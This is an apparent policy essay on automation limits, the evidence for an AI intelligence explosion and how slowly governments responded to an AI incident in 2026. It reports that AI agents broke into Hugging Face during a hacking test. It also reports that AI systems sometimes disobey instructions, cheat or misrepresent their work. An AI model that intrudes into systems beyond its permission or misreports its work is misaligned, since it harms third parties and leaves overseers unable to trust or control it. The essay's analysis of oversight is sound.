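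Unions have had more success at stopping bills than at passing them. By May 2026, labor groups had already blocked proposals favorable to driverless-vehicle developers in at least eight states that year, including New York and Virginia, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026). Where companies can't operate until the law changes, unions can protect drivers by blocking the change, without having to win a new ban.

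Requiring a human driver would remove most of the savings that Aurora promises, since the customer would still have to pay someone to sit in the cab. The safety argument for the requirement is easier to test than the jobs argument. If driverless trucks turned out to crash less often than trucks with a person on board, unions would have to defend the requirement on economic grounds alone.

### AI therapy in Illinois

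Illinois restricted the automation of therapy to protect patients. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which the governor signed in August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI to schedule appointments, handle billing or prepare notes, but they may not let it talk with clients therapeutically, detect their emotions or make independent decisions about their treatment. AI may draft a treatment plan, but a professional has to review and approve it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

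Mario Treto, who heads Illinois's licensing department, said that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals," as Open Minds reported in *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*. His reason combines concern for safety with the value of being cared for by a person. The law may also protect therapists' incomes, but that is not its stated purpose.

The act took effect immediately, and there is no good evidence yet about whether patients are better off, which depends largely on what they do instead. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and its definition of therapeutic communication covers only clinical or professional settings. It may therefore not cover someone who confides in a general-purpose chatbot. If so, patients could keep using an unsupervised chatbot at home, but a licensed therapist could not offer them a carefully supervised one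 between sessions.

### Gas station attendants

The bans on self-service gasoline in New Jersey and Oregon provide the longest record of limits on automation at work. New Jersey adopted its ban in 1949 and Oregon followed in 1951, both citing safety and jobs. Early pumps were riskier than modern ones, but safety was not the only motive. In the late 1940s, a New Jersey station owner named Irving Reingold undercut his competitors by letting drivers fill their own tanks. According to The Conversation, the competitors tried to intimidate him, including with a drive-by shooting at his station, and then proposed the ban.

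In 1968, 23 states banned self-service gasoline, but by 1992 only New Jersey and Oregon still did, according to *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market* (Johnson and Romeo, 2000). Oregon let drivers in rural counties pump their own gas from 2018 and ended its general ban in 2023. New Jersey's ban remains in force, with fines of $50 to $250 for a first offense, rising to $500 for each later one, according to *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (West Virginia University's Knee Center, 2026).

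Self-service is an unusual kind of automation because the customer takes over much of the work. In *Customer-Employee Substitution* (2017), Basker, Foster and Klimek studied census records of American gas stations from 1977 to 1992. They found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than comparable full-service stations. This appeared in official statistics as higher productivity, although part of the gain came from drivers' unpaid work.

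The Oregon Office of Economic Analysis (2012) reached a similar estimate by comparing Oregon with neighboring Washington, which allowed self-service. It calculated that Oregon would have had 7,403 station workers instead of 9,810 if it had employed as many per resident as Washington. That is 2,407 fewer jobs, again about a quarter. The comparison attributes the entire difference between the two states to the ban, so the true effect may have been smaller.

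Economists have studied prices more closely. Johnson and Romeo estimated how much self-service gasoline the two states' stations would have sold without the bans, and concluded that the bans raised stations' margins by 3 to 5 cents a gallon. *Self-Service Bans and Gasoline Prices* (Melo 2023) used Oregon's partial repeal as a natural experiment, comparing changes in individual stations' daily prices from 2016 to 2019 between counties that gained self-service and counties that did not. Oil price increases would have affected both groups, so the comparison largely removes their effect. Prices fell by 4.4 cents a gallon where drivers could serve themselves, which would save a household with three drivers about $90 a year. Melo expects a larger effect in New Jersey and in Oregon's cities, where wages are higher.

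Not everyone accepts that the bans cost drivers money. Scott (2007), in *Fill'er Up*, defends them as good policy, and the Knee Center writes that Oregon's data showed no clear change in prices, though other fluctuations may have hidden one. Melo's method accounts for those fluctuations, so his estimate is better evidence of the rural repeal's effect. The statewide repeal may have had less effect. Oregon still requires stations to staff at least half of their open pumps and charge the same price at all of them, according to the Hermiston Herald's *Self-serve gasoline is legal across Oregon*.

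Melo's figures, which imply that each driver paid about $29 a year, allow a rough estimate of the cost per job. If all of Oregon's roughly 3 million licensed drivers paid that much, the statewide ban cost about $87 million a year to preserve about 2,400 jobs. That is about $36,000 per job, slightly more than a full-time attendant would earn at the $16 an hour typical in New Jersey. In return, drivers had their tanks filled for them, which some wanted and others would have declined.

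The bans did less for small businesses. One declared aim was to protect small stations, but Johnson and Romeo found that the bans gave them little protection.

A job as a gas station attendant can matter a great deal to someone with few other options. Portland Monthly's *Oil Crisis* (2024) describes an Oregon man whose job at the pumps let him quit recycling cans after six years. But vacancies for attendants in Oregon rose from 200 in 2017 to 596 in 2022, and employers considered 93% of them difficult to fill. A ban on self-service that protects workers when jobs are scarce can leave stations short of staff in a tight labor market.

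Voters can become attached to laws like New Jersey's ban on self-service gas. In a 2022 poll, nearly three in four residents opposed lifting the ban, and Governor Phil Murphy had earlier called repeal "political suicide." In another poll that year, a slight majority supported allowing self-service if stations still had to offer full service, suggesting that many residents wanted to keep the attendants but not have to use them.

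### Softer tools

The Senate HELP Committee minority staff mainly want workers to share the gains from automation, through a shorter working week, a tax on robots and much larger unions. They do not propose banning the automation of any job. They would also require large corporations to give workers at least 20% of their stock and let them elect at least 45% of the board. Workers with that much influence could accept a machine that relieved them of heavy lifting and resist one that only cut their pay.

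Notice periods give people time to look for work while they still have an income. American law already requires many large employers to announce mass layoffs 60 days ahead, which would more than cover the five extra weeks of job searching that Goldman found. But layoff notices don't help young applicants whom companies never hire because AI now does the entry-level work. The port contract requires the employer to consult the union earlier than a layoff notice would come, when the union can still influence what the employer buys.

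Many politicians favor retraining. In a report, Rep. Foushee's office (2025) calls the need for retraining urgent as automation spreads. Retraining works best when automation is slow or affects only a few occupations. If AI were improving very quickly, it could learn a skill before a student finished a two-year course in it.

A robot tax would make automation more expensive without forbidding it. Employers would still automate when the savings exceeded the tax, so the most valuable uses could go ahead and the revenue could help pay for benefits. Deciding what to tax is difficult. Factory robots are easy to count, but it is harder to assess an accounting firm that might replace ten clerks with a software subscription. A gas station that switched to self-service would owe nothing, because customers would do the attendant's work themselves.

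The staff also propose a 32-hour week with no loss in pay. For someone who now works 40 hours, this would raise hourly pay by 25%. Employers who needed the same number of hours would have to hire more people, which could spread the remaining work. But the higher hourly cost would also give them another reason to automate. Basker and colleagues found that gas stations used more self-service pumps where the minimum wage was higher, though this correlation does not prove that wages were the cause.

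### Why these rules would barely affect an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion would begin inside AI companies, where none of these restrictions applies, so a developer could let AI agents take over its research without violating any of them.

Workplace bans could slow AI development indirectly by shrinking the market for AI products. The effect would probably be small unless the bans spread to programming and office work, where AI companies have many of their customers. A ban that covered programmers and researchers at AI companies would in practice be a ban on automating research, and it would have the same problems of definition.

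Concerns about job loss and an intelligence explosion overlap in the automation of software engineering. The Senate staff warn that software engineers are now creating their own replacements, which could in turn create replacements of their own. They present this as a threat to jobs, but it also describes recursive self-improvement. Employees of an AI company could respond as the dockworkers did, by bargaining for a contract. It could require human involvement in every research project and early consultation before the company automates more of the work, but the employees would have to secure it while the company still needed them.

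If an intelligence explosion happened anyway, limits on workplace automation could slow job losses in the occupations they covered and give governments more time to organize support. The limits would also come under much greater pressure than existing ones. New Jersey drivers tolerate paying a few extra cents a gallon under the state's ban on self-service gas, but they might be less patient if a human accountant or lawyer cost a hundred times as much as an equally good AI system.

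## How likely is a sharp acceleration?

AI is already speeding up AI research at leading companies. Whether this becomes an intelligence explosion depends on how large the speed-up is once AI does nearly all the research, and on whether it then reinforces itself or fades. The evidence about the current speed-up is fairly good, but predictions about full automation rely mainly on a simple model and rough estimates of its inputs.

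### What AI does in research now

AI systems wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Code is only one part of research, but Chan and colleagues also cite a broader company figure. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

If AI had contributed nothing beyond the 26%, Anthropic would have got about a third more work done than its staff could have done alone. It is hard to predict AI's future share from two measurements. If it kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would reach 90% around September 2027. But the ratio of AI's work to people's work roughly doubled every month between March and August, and if that continued, the share would reach 90% around the end of 2026. Even then, people might still be making the decisions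 that the rest of the work depended on.

OpenAI's September figure was 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day its research staff worked. Taken literally, agents did about three quarters of the work. The two companies' figures are not comparable, although OpenAI's appears higher, because an agent's day may be worth much less than a researcher's and people may have supervised some of the work closely.

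The best AI systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks that took seconds. One automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. But Chan and colleagues also describe serious weaknesses. AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

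### From more code to faster progress

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found in an early-2025 trial that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster. METR believes AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but its later trial provided only very weak evidence of how much.

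Even a real gain in speed may not produce an equal gain in useful work. METR (2026) distinguishes the two in a survey report because people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth their time. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to build an elaborate chart of a project and learn nothing from it.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used the growth in Anthropic's code to estimate the growth in its research output. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not help with the other half. Under a standard economic model, their output would then rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. AI may use more lines of code to do the same job, which would reduce the factor to around two.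 Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though others at METR disagree with it.

The company's overall progress rises by less than its researchers' productivity, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that raises the speed-up from labor to the power 0.55. If eight times as much code makes each researcher 2.8 times as productive, and computing power stays the same, research goes about 1.8 times as fast.

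### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR later examined Anthropic's progress more directly, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success.

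METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic's newer, unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

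The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about the test tasks' difficulty give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later change look larger. METR's team was not unanimous, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

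The choice of scale is a deeper problem. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks steady in Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, but is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A combined score for AI has no natural scale either, so whether progress is "twice as fast" depends partly on how the score's designers spaced the points.

Some of the acceleration may have come from hiring, which one Anthropic researcher thought was probably the biggest factor. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. If both of METR's central estimates are right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

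New methods have accelerated AI progress before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A single advance can speed up progress for a while without starting a feedback loop.

Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check but said the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR also did not try the unreleased models itself.

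According to Brinsa, a public Anthropic report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In a private version that METR read, however, Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

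### Why a tenfold gain in labor may only double progress

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the figure could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the redacted evidence.

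AI models improve because developers use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. For better methods alone to double the overall rate of progress, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of the required speed-up, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labor needed keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate is that doubling overall progress today would take ten times as much labor.

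She compares this to every researcher doing ten days of work for each day that passes outside the company. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and might repeat one another's work.

If Cotra is right, AI has already multiplied research labor enormously, yet progress has only doubled because limited computing power and harder problems hold research back. Doubling progress again would therefore take far more than twice the labor, although AI might supply it.

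### A model of the feedback loop

To estimate what would happen after full automation, Chan and colleagues adapt an economic model of how research produces new ideas:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of effective research labor. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, doubling research labor doubles the speed of progress. If λ is smaller, doubling labor helps less, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

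While people do the research, a company increases E mainly by hiring. Once AI does all of it, better software also increases E, because doubling a model's efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers. Chan and colleagues therefore assume that E is proportional to A, or E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c · A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, this rate rises as the software improves, so each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort, and progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

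Chan and colleagues work out an example in which λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If λ were 0.8 and β were 1.0, r would be 0.8 and each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last.

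| Doubling of software quality | Accelerating case (r ≈ 1.4) | Fading case (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.2 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 5.9 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 7.8 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine together | About 17 months | About 75 months |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times better in both cases. In the accelerating case, this takes about 17 months, and progress speeds up to more than ten times today's pace. In the fading case, it takes more than six years, and progress slows to less than a third of today's pace.

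However, an r below 1 does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Both columns start at today's pace, but full automation could first greatly increase the amount of research labor. If it multiplied labor by ten in the fading case, progress would start about 6.3 times as fast (10^0.8), and the nine doublings would take 12 months instead of 75. Progress would slow throughout, but society would still have to absorb more than six years of progress in one year. Ord likewise warns that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers of an explosion, even without further acceleration.

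This calculation leaves out limits on data and computing power, as does the example from Chan and colleagues. With those limits, ten times the labor would produce a smaller jump.

### How uncertain r is

The values in the accelerating case come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 analysis of historical data on three areas of AI research. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals, the ranges they think have a 90% chance of containing r, are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values at which progress would fade.

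These differences would determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. If β stayed at 1.01, each doubling would take about 54% longer than the last with an r of 0.38, but only about a fifth as long with an r of 3.21.

The prediction of an explosion calls for caution because it depends on an unusually high return to extra researchers. The average estimate of λ is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. In the original economic model, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1, because additional researchers get in one another's way. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would fall just below 1 and the acceleration would disappear. This does not disprove Ho and Whitfill's estimate, because their data might support a different β if λ were lower.

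Growth in computing power may have inflated the estimate. Developers' computing power and research staff grew at the same time, so some of the progress the analysis attributes to researchers may have depended on more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains when they use little. In a software-driven explosion, labor would grow while the stock of chips stayed roughly constant, so r could be lower than in the past.

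Other errors could go in the opposite direction. Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates leave out improvements made after an AI system's initial training, including better ways for it to use tools. More capable AI researchers could also have ideas that no number of weaker ones would have. If so, research labor would grow faster than in the model.

The data on labor are crude too. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who published papers in each area, which misses contributors from neighboring fields. Economists have tested this kind of model against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion. Even a perfect measurement of r today might not apply to a workforce of millions of AI systems.

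### Shortages of computing power and data

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose a convincing test requires 1% of the computing power of a full training run. A company that used as much computing power for tests as for training one model could run 100 tests, whether it had a thousand researchers or a million. More efficient training wouldn't raise that limit if the company used the freed computing power to train a more capable model, which would need larger tests.

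Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this problem in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments remain informative, computing power may not be a decisive obstacle. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, but some ideas that work on a small scale fail on a larger one, and nobody knows which pattern will prevail.

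AI systems that do research could also learn to choose better experiments. If a person finds one good idea in every 100 experiments and an AI finds one in every 10, the AI finds ten times as many good ideas with the same chips. This advantage is limited, because even a researcher who always chose the right experiment would have to wait for the result.

Data are another constraint, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers increasingly avoid this limit by having models generate attempts at problems and learn from the ones that succeed. Much AI research suits this method because a computer can measure whether a change made training faster.

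Progress in other fields could be slower. An AI system that proposes a new drug may have to wait months for a laboratory result, and nobody has a simple test for good political judgment. Ord warns that even unlimited efficiency might not produce an AI better than people at everything. An intelligence explosion could produce systems far beyond human ability in coding and mathematics but not in much else. They could still be dangerous in cyberattacks, though they might not speed up medicine nearly as much.

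### Tasks that still need people and time

A small amount of work that AI cannot do could limit how much research speeds up. If AI did 90% of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go at most ten times as fast. Raising AI's share to 95% would only double that limit, to 20 times, and raising it to 99% would bring the limit to 100 times.

Economists have found that sufficiently rapid automation could, in principle, overcome this problem. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Tom Davidson, Anton Korinek and others that models AI increasingly automating both software and hardware research. In that model, an explosion is possible even if some tasks resist automation for a while. But researchers have little data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow progress. Choosing a promising research direction is an obvious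 candidate, although in some situations AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed.

Long training runs could also slow progress, because in the accelerating case the third doubling takes only 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. If every doubling required a new three-month training run, progress could never exceed 1.5 times its starting pace. Developers could raise this limit by improving existing models, training more efficiently, or achieving several doublings with each new model.

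Chan and colleagues' model has no minimum time for each round of improvement. If its accelerating case continued without limit, all the remaining doublings would fit into about 19 months, after which the software would be infinitely good. They do not expect this to happen, since r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

Ord considers it plausible that automation would first accelerate progress by shortening each round of improvement. Once the rounds could not get any shorter, progress would continue at a high but steady percentage rate, which could still be dangerously fast. It would then level off as the remaining improvements ran out.

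He also shows that measurements over a limited period cannot prove whether an explosion is under way. Monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% fit both the start of a runaway process and a much milder curve. Near the threshold, small differences in the numbers lead to very different outcomes, and current measurements of AI capabilities are too rough to detect those differences.

### What researchers expect

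METR's results surprised some people who study this question closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the past couple of years. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on automation and concluded that Claude models could lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that full automation could be close by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues are more cautious about dates. They note that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If this continued, AI could carry out research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

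*The economics of recursive self-improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues (July 2026), examines when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without growth in human labor or training compute. Chan and colleagues cite it in support of their judgment that productivity gains are still too small for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR later found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

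Anthropic's employees disagree on how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life." This is an important qualification to the extrapolations, because the simple feedback model applies only after AI has taken over the entire process.

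These views come mostly from people who already considered rapid acceleration worth studying, so they may not represent AI researchers as a whole. But several of them had underestimated the recent speed-up, which is some evidence that they don't simply expect the most dramatic outcome. Some further acceleration looks likely. A tenfold acceleration is a realistic possibility, but the evidence is too weak to give it a precise probability.

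### The measurement that would help most

The most useful measurement would be how much faster AI research goes when a company adds AI researchers but no more computing power for experiments. A software-driven explosion would create this situation, and historical data cannot isolate the effect of adding researchers because labor and computing power grew together.

An AI company could test how likely a sharp acceleration is by giving several similar research teams the same chips for experiments but different numbers of AI agents, then comparing how much each team improved training efficiency. If a team with ten times as many agents made barely more progress, an explosion without new hardware would look much less likely. If it progressed several times as fast, and its improvements also worked in the largest models, the case for a sharp acceleration would be much stronger. To find out how quickly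 new ideas were becoming harder to find, the company would have to repeat the test as its models improved.

Developers could also report how long each round of improvement takes, as Ord recommends. This would help show how soon training time might limit progress. Standard capability tests are becoming less useful for this purpose, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

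Some of the missing evidence may already exist. Publishing what Anthropic redacted could change outsiders' estimates before anyone runs a new experiment.

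## Could governments act in time if they waited?

The case for early preparation assumes that governments would respond too slowly if they waited for clear signs of an acceleration. AI agents caused a serious incident in July 2026, and how governments responded in the rest of that year is a rough test of this assumption.

### From the break-in to the first deadlines

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test and had not yet released the most capable model involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. OpenAI did not know they were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face announced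 the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged its part the following week, on July 21.

A fuller account came five weeks later, on August 26, when OpenAI published a 37-page report. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published 91 pages on how the agents had worked together. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13.

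Governments and companies then took these steps:

| Date | Step | Days since OpenAI's disclosure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 21, 2026 | Leaders call for control of frontier AI | 62 | None |
| September 29, 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | 70 | None |
| November 9, 2026 | Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call | 111 | None |
| November 16, 2026 | California sues OpenAI | 118 | Depends on the court |
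| December 31, 2026 | Accord companies are due to have hired auditors | 163 | None |
| January 31, 2027 | Accord companies are due to have minimum internal standards | 194 | None |

Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They cited recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards and entering real-world systems without permission. They asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work toward an international institution that could set standards. Neither the United States nor China signed. Testing before release would not by itself have prevented the July break-in, which happened during such a test.

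The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came eight days later. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control it calls for. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of fixing problems. None of these layers concerns how much AI research a company automates.

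The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing," while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The September text had no dates. On December 3, administration officials and the companies agreed on some deadlines, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who had not yet examined anything. The commitment to an independent board review is even weaker, because the companies "will aim" to hold one by January 31, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

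The Paris Call is more detailed. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, including for loss of control, and say they will publish the results that are not sensitive. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they also promise to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, from a model's development onward. The French and Canadian governments published slightly different texts, and only the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the urgent priorities. The declaration carries no penalties in either version, and of the six Accord companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic are listed as signatories.

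Only California's lawsuit could force a company to do anything. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). California could act within four months because it already had laws and lawyers to enforce them. But a lawsuit follows an incident, and a court may take years to decide the case.

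### Six months against seventeen

The last of the Accord's deadlines falls a little over six months after OpenAI's disclosure. In the accelerating case of the growth model, AI progress reaches ten times today's pace in about 17 months. If governments started their response on the first day of that acceleration and took as long as in 2026, they would finish when progress was about 1.5 times as fast as today, almost 11 months before it reached ten times. If they waited to start until progress was about 2.3 times as fast as today, they would finish just as it reached ten times.

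Even then, they would have had only voluntary standards. Binding rules usually take longer. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor of Illinois signed a law in July 2026 that requires outside audits of large AI developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028. That delay is at least 17 months, as long as the whole acceleration in the model. California's law took effect sooner, about three months after the governor signed it. None of these periods includes the time legislators spent drafting and debating the bills.

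A determined government could move faster than governments did in 2026. The Trump administration was not trying to write a binding rule, since the vice president had praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In March 2020, Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion two weeks after the president declared the pandemic a national emergency, but much of that money went out through existing agencies and banks. A law that sent inspectors into AI companies would need inspectors who understood automated research and had secure places to work.

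In 2026, governments already had several years of international work to draw on. The Paris Call builds on that work, including safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul and a network of government bodies that evaluate AI. Without it, even a voluntary declaration might have taken longer.

The comparison also depends on progress accelerating. The 17 months in that case begin only when AI does all AI research, which it does not do yet. If progress slowed instead, the same improvement in software could take more than six years. A six-month response would then be fast enough, but a government that waits is relying on this slower case.

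### What the law requires inside AI companies

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how American and European rules treat internal deployment, a company's own use of its AI systems. Internal systems often have fewer safeguards and more access than commercial products. For example, an internal research agent might be able to start a training run on the developer's computers, which a customer's chatbot cannot do.

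Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026, before Illinois adopted SB 315. The dates for the state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | In force | Main duties that reach internal use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Risk framework, confidential quarterly summaries, incident reports within 15 days | Nobody independently checks the summaries |
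| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Nearly the same, plus registration and incident reports within 72 hours | Same, and no protection for whistleblowers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other state laws, plus yearly independent audits | Audits start only in 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Risk assessment throughout a model's life, reports of serious incidents | Companies judge which changes are important enough to reassess |

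California and New York require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also review these assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively," so a company whose engineers had relied on a new model for weeks could argue that it was only testing the model.

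Quarterly summaries may also come too late. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily in February through further training and new tools. By March it could be much more capable, although the company might have considered each change too small to report. In the last three months of the 17-month acceleration, software quality would double about four times. Officials would learn almost nothing about the systems in use at the end of that period from a summary written at the start.

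The state laws also leave officials relying on what the company tells them. Officials receive summaries instead of test results, and neither California nor New York can verify the summaries. New York's register will list the developers but not the systems they use internally. Deadlines for reporting incidents don't help much if the company doesn't know what has happened, as OpenAI didn't in July. The penalties are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to the main duties.

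A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give officials more access by letting them demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But its ban on noncompliant deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. Officials would also have to know that an internal system existed before they could ask about it.

European law covers more internal use, at least in principle, because the AI Act applies when a company puts a system into service for its own use. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models. Companies that sign the code of practice must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but they decide for themselves whether a change is material. They owe regulators a detailed report only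 when they put the model on the market.

None of the provisions Kwon and Casper describe limits how much of a company's research AI may do, or requires the company to report that share. A developer could automate all of its research and still comply with them. Illinois's audits could fix the problem of unverified summaries, but they would measure the pace of automation only if auditors asked about it.

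### Indicators that could give warning

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. AI's scores on research tasks could give the earliest warning, because a system must be able to do the work before a company can hand it over. But high scores show that automation is getting closer without showing how close it is, because real research has vaguer goals and takes longer than a test. Tests also stop measuring improvement once AI systems reach the tests' upper limits, as Claude Opus 4.6 had done on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests by early 2026.

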